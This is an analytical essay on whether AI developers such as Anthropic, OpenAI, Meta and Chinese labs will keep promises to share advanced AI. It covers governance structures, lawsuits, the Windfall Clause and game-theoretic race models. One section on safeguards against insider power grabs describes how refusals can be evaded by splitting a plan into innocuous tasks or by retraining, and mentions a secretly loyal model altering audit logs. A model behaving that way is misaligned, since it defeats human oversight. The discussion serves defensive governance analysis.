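Anthropic's lobbying is harder to interpret. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and let the state sue if the plans were inadequate. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and most of the provisions for enforcement before harm occurred. Legislators made most of the changes Anthropic wanted. The company then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, a lighter transparency law. By June 2026 Amodei wanted the federal government to be able to block dangerous releases.

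Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that only it can afford. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion column, similarly describes the company's warnings as part of a campaign to rig the industry's rules. The timing of Anthropic's positions doesn't show whether they are right. A selfish company might oppose strict rules while it was small and support them once it was rich, but a company that became more worried as its models improved would do the same. Anthropic's support for exemptions is more informative, because it has repeatedly backed rules that spare smaller developers, which would be odd if it wanted to crush them. Those exemptions don't help a mid-sized rival just above the threshold, though.

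Anthropic has also weakened some of its commitments. In its October 2023 safety policy, it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training if necessary, but it left this out of later versions. It has since agreed to spend huge sums on compute, and would presumably owe much of that money even if it stopped training. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle the model weights.

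Moskovitz and other early backers reportedly understood Amodei to have promised that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. Some employees have since described this as the company's strategy at the time, not a commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the best models then available. This account is partly hearsay, like Baker's story, but some of the people who heard the assurance are named, and the company's later conduct is public.

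Anthropic's record supports scepticism about its promises. It has kept them least reliably where keeping them would have slowed the company down, though it did pause some risky training for several weeks this year. A charitable reading is that a young company learned which promises were practical, but this would be more convincing if Anthropic had announced and explained the changes.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most convincing example of the company acting at its own expense. PC Gamer reports that Amodei refused to remove safeguards that stop the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by blacklisting the company. A would-be dictator would want obedient AI soldiers and automated surveillance, so the refusal bears directly on the danger of concentrated power. It also won Anthropic admirers, and the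 company's sales kept growing, but Amodei could not have counted on that at the time.

The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to limit how a government uses its models, but no evidence that it would share the weights or let outsiders decide how it uses them. In the dispute, a private company was deciding what an elected government could do with a powerful technology, an arrangement Amodei later called uncomfortable.

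Anthropic's warnings may also have hurt the company. About five in every 1,000 words that Anthropic and Amodei published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman, according to a *Financial Times* count in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Critics think these warnings helped persuade Washington to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June. Anthropic had also disputed how serious the security flaw behind the decision was, and Fable and Mythos went offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The possible harm to Anthropic makes it less likely that the warnings were just marketing, but doesn't rule it out, because marketing can backfire.

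### Meta and Google DeepMind

Of the American developers, Meta has changed the most in recent years. It released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 and those of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, in 2024. Zuckerberg said that year that giving models away did not hurt Meta's revenue because the company did not make its money by selling access to them. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* adds that free Llama models undercut Meta's closed rivals. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without the weights, and its stronger successors are closed too.

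Zuckerberg has said that more capable models need more care, but Muse Spark, which Meta kept closed, scored only slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than Kimi K2.6, an open model from the same month. Keeping it closed would have prevented little harm unless it was much better at something dangerous that the index does not measure. Meta has also begun selling models, so free weights would now cost it revenue. This commercial explanation fits both the years when Meta released its best models and the year when it stopped. Releasing some version of Muse Spark after building a stronger model, as Meta has said it intends to, would not be strong evidence against that explanation.

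Google DeepMind promised less and published a great deal. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone, including OpenAI, could use. DeepMind gave away AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and put more than 200 million of its predictions online for free. DeepMind's publications do not fit well with the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" that Musk complained of in 2016, when he was a competitor trying to hire its staff.

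Like Meta, DeepMind has become less open as its research has become more commercially valuable. Its early openness was real, though perhaps partly a product of academic habit when the research earned little. It announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without the code, when its sister company Isomorphic Labs was already using the model to design drugs. After scientists protested, it gave academics the code and weights that November for non-commercial work. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI to protect its competitive position. Google releases the weights of its smaller Gemma models but not those of Gemini.

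### Why Chinese developers release weights

Chinese developers share the most, measured by what people can download today. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all released the weights of models that are among their most capable, and no American frontier developer does this now. The Chinese developers also made fewer grand promises about sharing AI with humanity than the American ones did.

They also have strong commercial reasons. A foreign company that would never send its data to servers in China can run Kimi K3 on its own machines. Open weights also help a developer that is short of chips, because other firms can serve the model. In July 2026, three days after announcing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it lacked computing power, according to the business news article *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026).

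A company that released weights for commercial advantage rather than on principle would stop once it had caught up and selling access paid better. Alibaba built its reputation on the open Qwen models but kept its newest flagship closed, which suggests a commercial motive. DeepSeek has been more consistent and publishes detailed methods as well as weights, so principle may play a larger part in its decisions, but it has not yet had a long lead over its competitors to give away.

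A developer's motive for releasing a model's weights matters to anyone relying on the next model being open too, but not to someone who has already downloaded the weights, since nobody can take them back.

### Who signed the open-weights letter

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published the letter in defence of open-weight models. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic never did. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft.

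Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, give start-ups and researchers more compute, and pay for shared data and testing tools. It defends distillation as a normal technique but accepts action against unlawful copying. It doesn't commit any signatory to releasing a model, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and still sell closed models.

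Most signatories had something to gain. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips, and 吕 reports that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. 吕 thinks Microsoft wanted to avoid depending on one closed supplier, although it is OpenAI's largest shareholder. Palantir, which sells software that runs on other companies' models, had just expanded a partnership with Nvidia to build open models for government agencies, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*.

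| Organisation | Signed | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 24 July | Selling chips to many more buyers |
| Microsoft | 24 July | Cloud customers, and less dependence on OpenAI |
| Meta | 24 July | Cheap models that weaken rivals' prices |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator (investors) | 24 July | Cheap models for the start-ups they fund |
| Google and OpenAI | 25–26 July | Goodwill from programmers, at little cost |
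| Anthropic | No | Less competition for its closed models |

A chipmaker can profit from open models and also believe they are good for the world, so these interests don't prove that anyone was lying. But nearly all of these organisations would have signed with or without that belief, so their signatures are weak evidence that they hold it. Hindustan Times calls OpenAI's motives mixed because the company had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models and then signed a letter defending distillation. The two positions are compatible because the letter makes an exception for unlawful copying, though holding both also suits OpenAI.

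OpenAI's case shows that a signature on the letter, or the lack of one, is weak evidence of which models a company will release. OpenAI had not signed by 25 July, and 吕 took this as a sign that it was defending its commercial position before a share sale. But Altman had welcomed the letter the day before, and OpenAI signed within days without any change in its business.

Anthropic's refusal to sign is more informative. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all depended on selling closed models, as Axios observed, so commercial interest alone does not explain why only Anthropic refused. Signing would have had no downside for the company and would have spared it much criticism. In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

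Sceptics base their case on the measures he proposed instead, which were to keep advanced chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation and require all sufficiently capable models to pass safety tests. AI Central argues that these measures suit Anthropic's commercial position, since the first two protect the money it has spent on training. Hindustan Times says all three favour companies that already own the compute.

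But Amodei also opposed the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly, a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models. He pointed out that it would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping hostile governments or criminals. The ban was under discussion in Washington, so a company interested only in its prices could have kept quiet. The refusal to sign therefore looks more like a real disagreement about safety than an attempt to keep competitors out of the market, even though the policies Amodei prefers would also benefit Anthropic.

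## What could hold a developer to its promise

A developer promises to share advanced AI while it still depends on researchers who could work elsewhere, investors who could back a rival, and governments that could restrict its exports. It has to act on that promise later, when it has something worth keeping to itself. By then AI may do the researchers' work, sales may have replaced the investors' money, and officials may rely on the company's models too heavily to switch them off. In that case, the developer would have the most to gain from breaking its promise just when nobody could punish it.

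A developer may break even a sincere promise, because the people who made it may have left, or may have persuaded themselves that the world is safer if they hold on to the technology a little longer. Outsiders therefore need a credible commitment, which is a promise they have reason to expect the developer to keep even when it would benefit from breaking it.

Developers are more likely to agree to such commitments early, before any of them has a clear lead. Suppose three developers each have a one-in-three chance of winning sole control of advanced AI. Each values sole control at 100, an equal share at 60, and a rival's victory at nothing. An equal share is worth more than a third of the whole because the first trillion dollars matters more than the third. Agreeing to share is worth 60 to each developer and the gamble only 33, so all three should sign. A developer that thought it had an 80%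 chance of winning would refuse, because its gamble is worth 80. Once a developer has won, it would gain 40 by breaking the agreement.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to accelerate research dramatically. In the example, the chance to agree ends even sooner, once one developer becomes confident of winning. Even an agreement signed early will hold only if someone can still make the winner lose more than 40 for breaking it.

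### OpenAI's profit cap and its board

When OpenAI set up a company to raise money in 2019, it capped what its first investors could earn at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in 10 million dollars could get back at most a billion. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, which was the case its designers had in mind.

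The non-profit's board was supposed to protect the mission in other ways. It could dismiss the chief executive, and TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable shares, pressed for his return. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

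The board had all the legal power it needed to fire Altman. But Microsoft had offered to hire the staff, so the directors could have ended up in charge of a company with no employees. Staff can often check a leader by refusing to cooperate, but here they used that power to protect Altman from the board that was supposed to oversee him. Whether or not the board was right to fire him, the episode shows that a board can't enforce a mission if its staff and funders would rather leave than accept its decision.

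OpenAI removed the profit cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Investors had pushed for the change. SoftBank, for example, could have halved its planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

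The table shows what the public gained and lost, assuming investors' claims under the old cap totalled a trillion dollars. It leaves out the Foundation's right to extra shares.

| Total paid to owners (invented figures) | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

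The new arrangement is better for the non-profit if OpenAI is very successful but doesn't dominate the economy, and much worse if it does. OpenAI gave up the profit cap when such dominance had become easier to imagine and the company needed a great deal of money from investors who wanted the cap removed.

OpenAI could not restructure entirely as it liked, because state attorneys general supervise charities. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the Foundation can order the company to halt a release. At least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. OpenAI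 must also warn the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

These conditions are stronger than the old cap in that officials outside the company can go to court over them, and a staff revolt can't remove an attorney general. But they would do little to make OpenAI share. The committee can stop a release but can't order one, so OpenAI could keep its best model to itself and still comply with every condition. Most of the Foundation's directors may also still sit on the board they are meant to supervise.

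### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects some of its directors. Under the original design, the Trust chose one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

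Anthropic's listing in November 2026 left the Trust's power over the board in place but added a second centre of control. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class of share | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
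| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| A | The public, and the founders individually | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the F share on ordinary matters. If they can't form a majority, its vote generally follows the split among A shares. The F share carries no right to profits, so the founders can give away nearly all their wealth and keep their votes. Their special power starts to lapse if their number stays below three for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that the company then waits another 450 days before buying back the F share for nothing.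 The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust could outlast the founders as the main centre of control.

The Trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him, and those directors would have to act together. In early October 2026, the Trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four was vacant, which left its directors without a majority. The chief executive breaks ties, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, so Amodei would have decided the matter if the Trust's three directors had voted against the other three.

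Other people may also be able to overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees do so if they act together. Before the listing, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the Trust without its consent, but thought the trust agreement probably let a large majority of them dissolve the Trust. Anthropic has not published that agreement, so outsiders can't tell how secure the Trust would be in a serious dispute.

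In 2023, Anthropic's general counsel told investors and clients that the company could not suffer a crisis like OpenAI's. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic about the Trust's design, said "Yes, I think we could" see one there, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Hadfield has the better argument, because Anthropic's employees hold valuable shares, as OpenAI's did, and a trust that replaced a popular chief executive would face the same threat of a walkout. The founders' votes would make such a fight even harder for the trust.

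The Trust is also a weak guarantee of sharing. Its mandate is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and a director could sincerely believe that withholding a model served that purpose. The current trustees are a global-health executive, the head of a national-security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It has not yet publicly overruled management.

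Shareholders can also try to enforce the public purpose in court. Delaware law ordinarily requires them to hold 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares to sue, which for Anthropic would have cost about $30 billion at the listing price. But in a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough, so many investment funds could now sue. The people the company is supposed to benefit can't sue unless they own shares, and courts defer to directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

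Amodei made a much stronger promise on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports him saying that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would not bend to business or political pressure. But Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development unless the rest of the industry does too. The two statements are compatible if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would hold back models it thought unsafe. If he meant more than that, only the board could hold him to it.

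### What the courts did not decide in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the most serious attempt so far to make a court enforce a developer's founding promises. Musk, who had given OpenAI 38 million dollars in its early years, sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had broken its charitable trust, that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at his expense, and that Microsoft had helped. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he sought 150 billion dollars in damages and Altman's removal. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* reports that he also wanted Brockman removed, and that the damages would have gone to OpenAI's non-profit.

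After a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed his claims. Each claim had its own cut-off date, in August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022 according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and any harm Musk suffered had come before those dates.

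The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI's founders had made a binding promise or whether OpenAI broke it. No court has decided what legal effect the founders' emails have, either. *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers said there was no binding agreement to remain purely a non-profit. Musk was right that he lost on a "calendar technicality", but that is no evidence that he would have won on the substance. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, and one of OpenAI's best arguments was that it had made the non-profit extremely rich.

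Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By July, his company xAI had appealed to that court in a separate trade secrets case involving OpenAI. If the judges revived the main lawsuit, Musk would still have to prove that there was a promise and that OpenAI broke it.

Time limits on lawsuits are especially a problem when a company abandons a promise gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, took Microsoft's money the same year and licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in 2020. Someone who had sued over the first step would have had little damage to show, because OpenAI wasn't yet worth much. By 2024 the supposed damage was 150 billion dollars, but it was too late to sue. A promise with dates and measurable terms would avoid some of this problem. If a developer promised to publish certain information every quarter, for instance, each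 missed report would be a new breach with its own deadline for suing.

The case also shows how few people can go to court over a promise to humanity. Musk could try because he had been a donor, but a member of the public who had only read OpenAI's launch statement would have had no claim. Even if Musk had won everything he asked for, the non-profit would have been richer and OpenAI would have had new leaders, but the public would have gained no right to use OpenAI's models or see their weights.

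### The Windfall Clause

A developer could instead sign a contract that somebody else can legally enforce. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out such a contract for sharing enormous profits. A company's profits would be measured as a share of world output and divided into bands, as with income tax, and each rate would apply only to the profits within its band. The table shows the payment under the paper's illustrative schedule for a company whose profits equal 2% of world output.

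| Profits, as a share of world output | Rate | Payment, as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% × 1% = 0.009% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% | 1% × 20% = 0.2% |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 |
| **Total** | | **0.209%** |

If world output is 120 trillion dollars a year, the company makes 2.4 trillion and pays about 251 billion. That is more than all governments now spend on foreign aid, but only about 10% of the company's profits. At profits of 1% of world output, it would pay 11 billion. The company owes nothing until its profits pass 120 billion dollars a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about 132 billion in 2025, so on these figures it would have owed about 120 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are far below that threshold.

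Promising to share profits is attractive partly because the profits are remote. A developer that sees a 1% chance of making 2.4 trillion dollars in some future year can expect to pay about 2.5 billion for that year, a hundredth of what it would owe if the profits came. It might well sign the clause now for the sake of its reputation, and would then be bound by terms it would never have agreed to later.

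To enforce the clause, someone would need the right to sue, perhaps a foundation set up to distribute the money or rivals that had signed the same clause. They would have to argue with the company about what counts as profit, because a company can shift earnings to an affiliate that never signed, or spend everything on chips and report no profit. A developer that used its best models only for its own research might make almost no profit while becoming more powerful than anyone else. A company strong enough to defy its government could ignore the contract altogether. Even a company that paid in full would keep nearly 90% of the money and all the models.

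Giving away shares in advance avoids some of these difficulties. Anthropic has put 846.8 million N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about 70 billion dollars at the listing price. If Anthropic paid out all its profits, the fund would receive more than the Windfall Clause would give while those profits were below about 1.3% of world output, and less above that level. The fund already has its shares, so nobody would have to make a dominant Anthropic hand them over. But the shares carry no general votes, and the fund is Anthropic's own, so its independence depends on the people who run it.

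### Letting everyone buy in

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom suggests spreading ownership more widely by letting anyone in the world buy shares in the company or companies developing AGI, which the host government would regulate. He compares this with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project and an international laboratory like CERN. Open investment would need no new treaty, since stock markets and company law already exist. It might also reduce conflict, because foreigners who own part of the leading company would profit from its success and so have less reason to sabotage it.

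This kind of sharing is automatic. If the company prospers, its share price rises and its shareholders are richer the same day. They can enforce their rights in ordinary courts, and a government that tried to confiscate the shares would anger millions of its own citizens as well as foreign investors.

The main objection to open investment is that people can buy only the shares they can afford. If the shares rise tenfold, someone who invested 100 dollars gains 900, someone who invested 10 million gains 90 million, and someone with no savings gains nothing. Many of the people who would most need the money if AI replaced their work have no savings. Bostrom accepts that open investment would not make ownership equal, but thinks it could still be more inclusive than the likely alternatives. Governments could include more people by buying shares for all their citizens, as in the public wealth funds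 that OpenAI favours.

Anthropic's listing resembles Bostrom's proposal in that the public can now buy part of a leading developer. It also shows how easily a company can sell a share of its profits without giving up control. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that holders of A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that stockholders vote on. A shareholder in Brazil might profit from Anthropic's success and still have no say in whether it keeps its best model to itself.

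Foreign shareholders are also less secure than they look, because their property rights depend on the host country's courts. A government that thought AI would decide a war might tax, freeze or seize their shares. Open investment would make this politically harder but could not prevent it, particularly if the government also had the strongest AI.

### Safeguards on a developer's own use

All these devices work through people and institutions outside the model. Technical safeguards could instead make it harder for a small group inside a developer to use the best model alone. They address the worst case, in which the group's AI helps it escape every court and regulator.

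One safeguard is to require several people to authorise sensitive uses. A developer could encrypt the weights and split the key into five parts, any three of which would unlock them. Suppose each key holder has a 20% chance of going along with an attempt to seize power. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three agree is about 6%. If all five take their lead from the same chief executive, they will probably agree or refuse together, and the chance rises to about 20%. Splitting the key among a company's own managers therefore gives much less protection than giving parts to outsiders such as a regulator, a court or a foreign partner.

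While the model is running, its weights sit unlocked in the memory of thousands of chips, and an engineer who could copy them from there would not need the key again. A developer would also want a way to act quickly in an emergency, and a group planning a coup would falsely declare an emergency to gain the same power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends a physical version of the same safeguard, with data centres and the chip supply chain spread across several democracies so that no single company or government could easily take control of all the hardware. This would depend on agreements between states, which bring their own difficulties.

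Outside auditors could find out what a developer does with models it hasn't released, but they would need records of who used the models, for what, and with how much compute. They could then notice, for example, that five executives were using a tenth of the company's chips for a project nobody else knew about. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is prepared to have outside evaluators embedded in the company. They should learn much more that way than by surveying employees or testing a finished product.

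An audit alone doesn't prevent anything, though. If the auditor reports to the board and the board does nothing, the public may never hear of it. Annual audits would be far too slow if AI research sped up tenfold, since several years' worth of progress could happen between two visits. Audits also depend on accurate records. An insider who controls the computers can often alter their logs, and a secretly loyal model that helped to keep the logs could do it for them.

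A developer can also train its models to refuse to help anyone take power illegally, including the developer's own leaders. Employees and soldiers can refuse such orders today, and models that did the same would keep some of that protection after replacing them. Because every copy has the same training, a good refusal would apply to millions of tasks at once, but a wording that got round one copy's refusal would also work on all the others.

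A model may see too little of a coup to recognise it. A request to list the officers at a base, or to find weaknesses in a television network, could come from a plotter or from someone trying to stop one. Anthropic's guardrails have already failed to make this kind of distinction, when they blocked Hugging Face from analysing an attack on Hugging Face's own systems. A group that divided its plan into enough ordinary-looking tasks might never trigger a refusal, and a model that refused enough requests to stop the plan would annoy many honest users.

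Anyone who can train the model can also train away its refusals, usually with far less compute than it took to build the model. Developers often keep versions without the usual safeguards for research and testing, and a would-be dictator inside the company would use one of those. The refusals therefore need other safeguards to back them up. Several people would have to approve any retraining, and auditors would have to check that the model running inside the company is the one it showed them. A developer could set this up fairly easily today, while its leaders still need their employees' consent and are not planning a coup.

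## How sharing pledges change the race among companies

A promise to share advanced AI can change how developers behave long before any of them wins the race to build it. A developer that expects a fair share of whatever its rivals build has less reason to cut corners to beat them. But the promise can draw more developers into the race, because a company that promises to win responsibly can attract staff and money.

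### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

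A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. When e is 0, the team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. To find the equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its safety alone, let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s·e to it, because it gets s instead of s(1 − e), so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

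s = μ / (n·e)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − s.

If μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible ability to the highest. In that case, with five teams and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.2 and the risk is 80%. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk to 60%, and then adding a sixth team raises it to 67%. The risk depends only on the number of teams multiplied by enmity, so going from five teams to six cancels out a one-sixth fall in enmity.

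These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or e for real companies. The model also covers only accidents, so if the winner controlled its AI perfectly and used it to become a dictator, that would count as a safe win.

### What a half-believed pledge would do

Sharing pledges reduce risk by lowering enmity between developers. As an illustration, suppose all five developers promise to share, and that a promise everyone fully believed would halve enmity from 1 to 0.5, cutting the risk from 80% to 60%. If each developer thinks there is only a 50% chance that a rival would keep its word, enmity falls to 0.75 and the risk to 73%. Half the belief therefore gives only about a third of the reduction in risk, 7 percentage points instead of 20.

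A pledge to share from only one of the five developers does even less to reduce the risk. If the others fully believe it, they fear that developer less, but it fears them as much as before. Average enmity is then 0.9 and the risk is roughly 78%.

Sharing money has little effect unless the winner gives away a lot. Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. If the winner gives away 40, split equally among the four losers, winning is worth 60 and losing is worth 10. Losing is still much worse, so enmity falls only to 0.83, and the risk is 76%. If all five companies received equal shares, none would have a reason to race.

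A pledge also has to cover what rivals fear losing. OpenAI's staff can already use Claude, so a promise of access to Claude for everyone would hardly reassure them about Anthropic winning. A promise of a vote on how Anthropic uses its strongest models might reassure them.

### When teams know who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own ability, x, it chooses a safety level of x / (n·e − e + 1), so weak teams take the biggest risks. If every team knows everyone's ability, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level is its lead in ability over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes more risk when the runner-up is close.

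The table gives the risk of disaster from the paper's formulas with μ at 1.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no abilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 6 teams, e = 0.5 | 67% | 76% | 72% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's ability, not even their own, which surprised the researchers. Real developers know a lot about their own models, so their choice is whether to tell each other. At an enmity of 0.5, telling each other lowers the risk. But it can raise the risk if ability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 5, five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 17% when teams know only their own ability and 39% when everything is public. A team that knows only its own ability takes risks only if it is weak, and weak teams rarely win. When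 abilities are public, even a strong team takes risks if another strong team is close behind.

Adding teams can lower the risk. When μ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own ability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. So the model supports promises to share the prize more clearly than it supports either promises to share information about progress or having fewer developers.

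### How promises bring in new developers

OpenAI's founders entered the race partly because they did not want Google to win it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared". Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and Anthropic's other founders left OpenAI because they did not think its leaders were taking their concerns seriously.

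Each group that joins the race could sincerely believe it was making the world safer and still make the race more dangerous. Suppose there is one developer, a group of outsiders has an enmity of 1 towards it, and μ is 1. If the outsiders stay out, the developer can take full precautions, but they value its success at nothing. If they enter, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. The outsiders then win half the time and succeed safely in half of those cases, so entering is worth 0.25 to them, but the chance of a safe outcome falls from 100% to 50%. Someone who feared a dictatorship by the first developer might still want the outsiders to enter, but someone who didn't care which company won would not.

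A promise to be the responsible winner also helps a new company compete. OpenAI used its promise of openness to recruit researchers at low pay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates do.

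This is part of what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic would develop safety methods and competition for staff and customers would push other companies to copy them. This fits the model, because a method that makes precautions less of a burden gives every team less reason to skip them. A newcomer joining as the sixth team would have to reduce that burden by one-sixth for everyone to cancel out the danger it adds. That is a substantial contribution but not an absurd one, and Anthropic publishes much of its safety research.

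Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade if those practices are still badly inadequate, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can set a good example from second place. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz also criticised Amodei for justifying the race by arguing that others will go ahead regardless. That argument may be true for each company separately, but each company that acts on it strengthens the case for the others to race.

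### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result from different assumptions. Two players can each deploy AGI first. Deploying costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the player that comes second gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are

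leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a player compares the two positions. A player therefore prefers to lead whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), however bad the disaster is.

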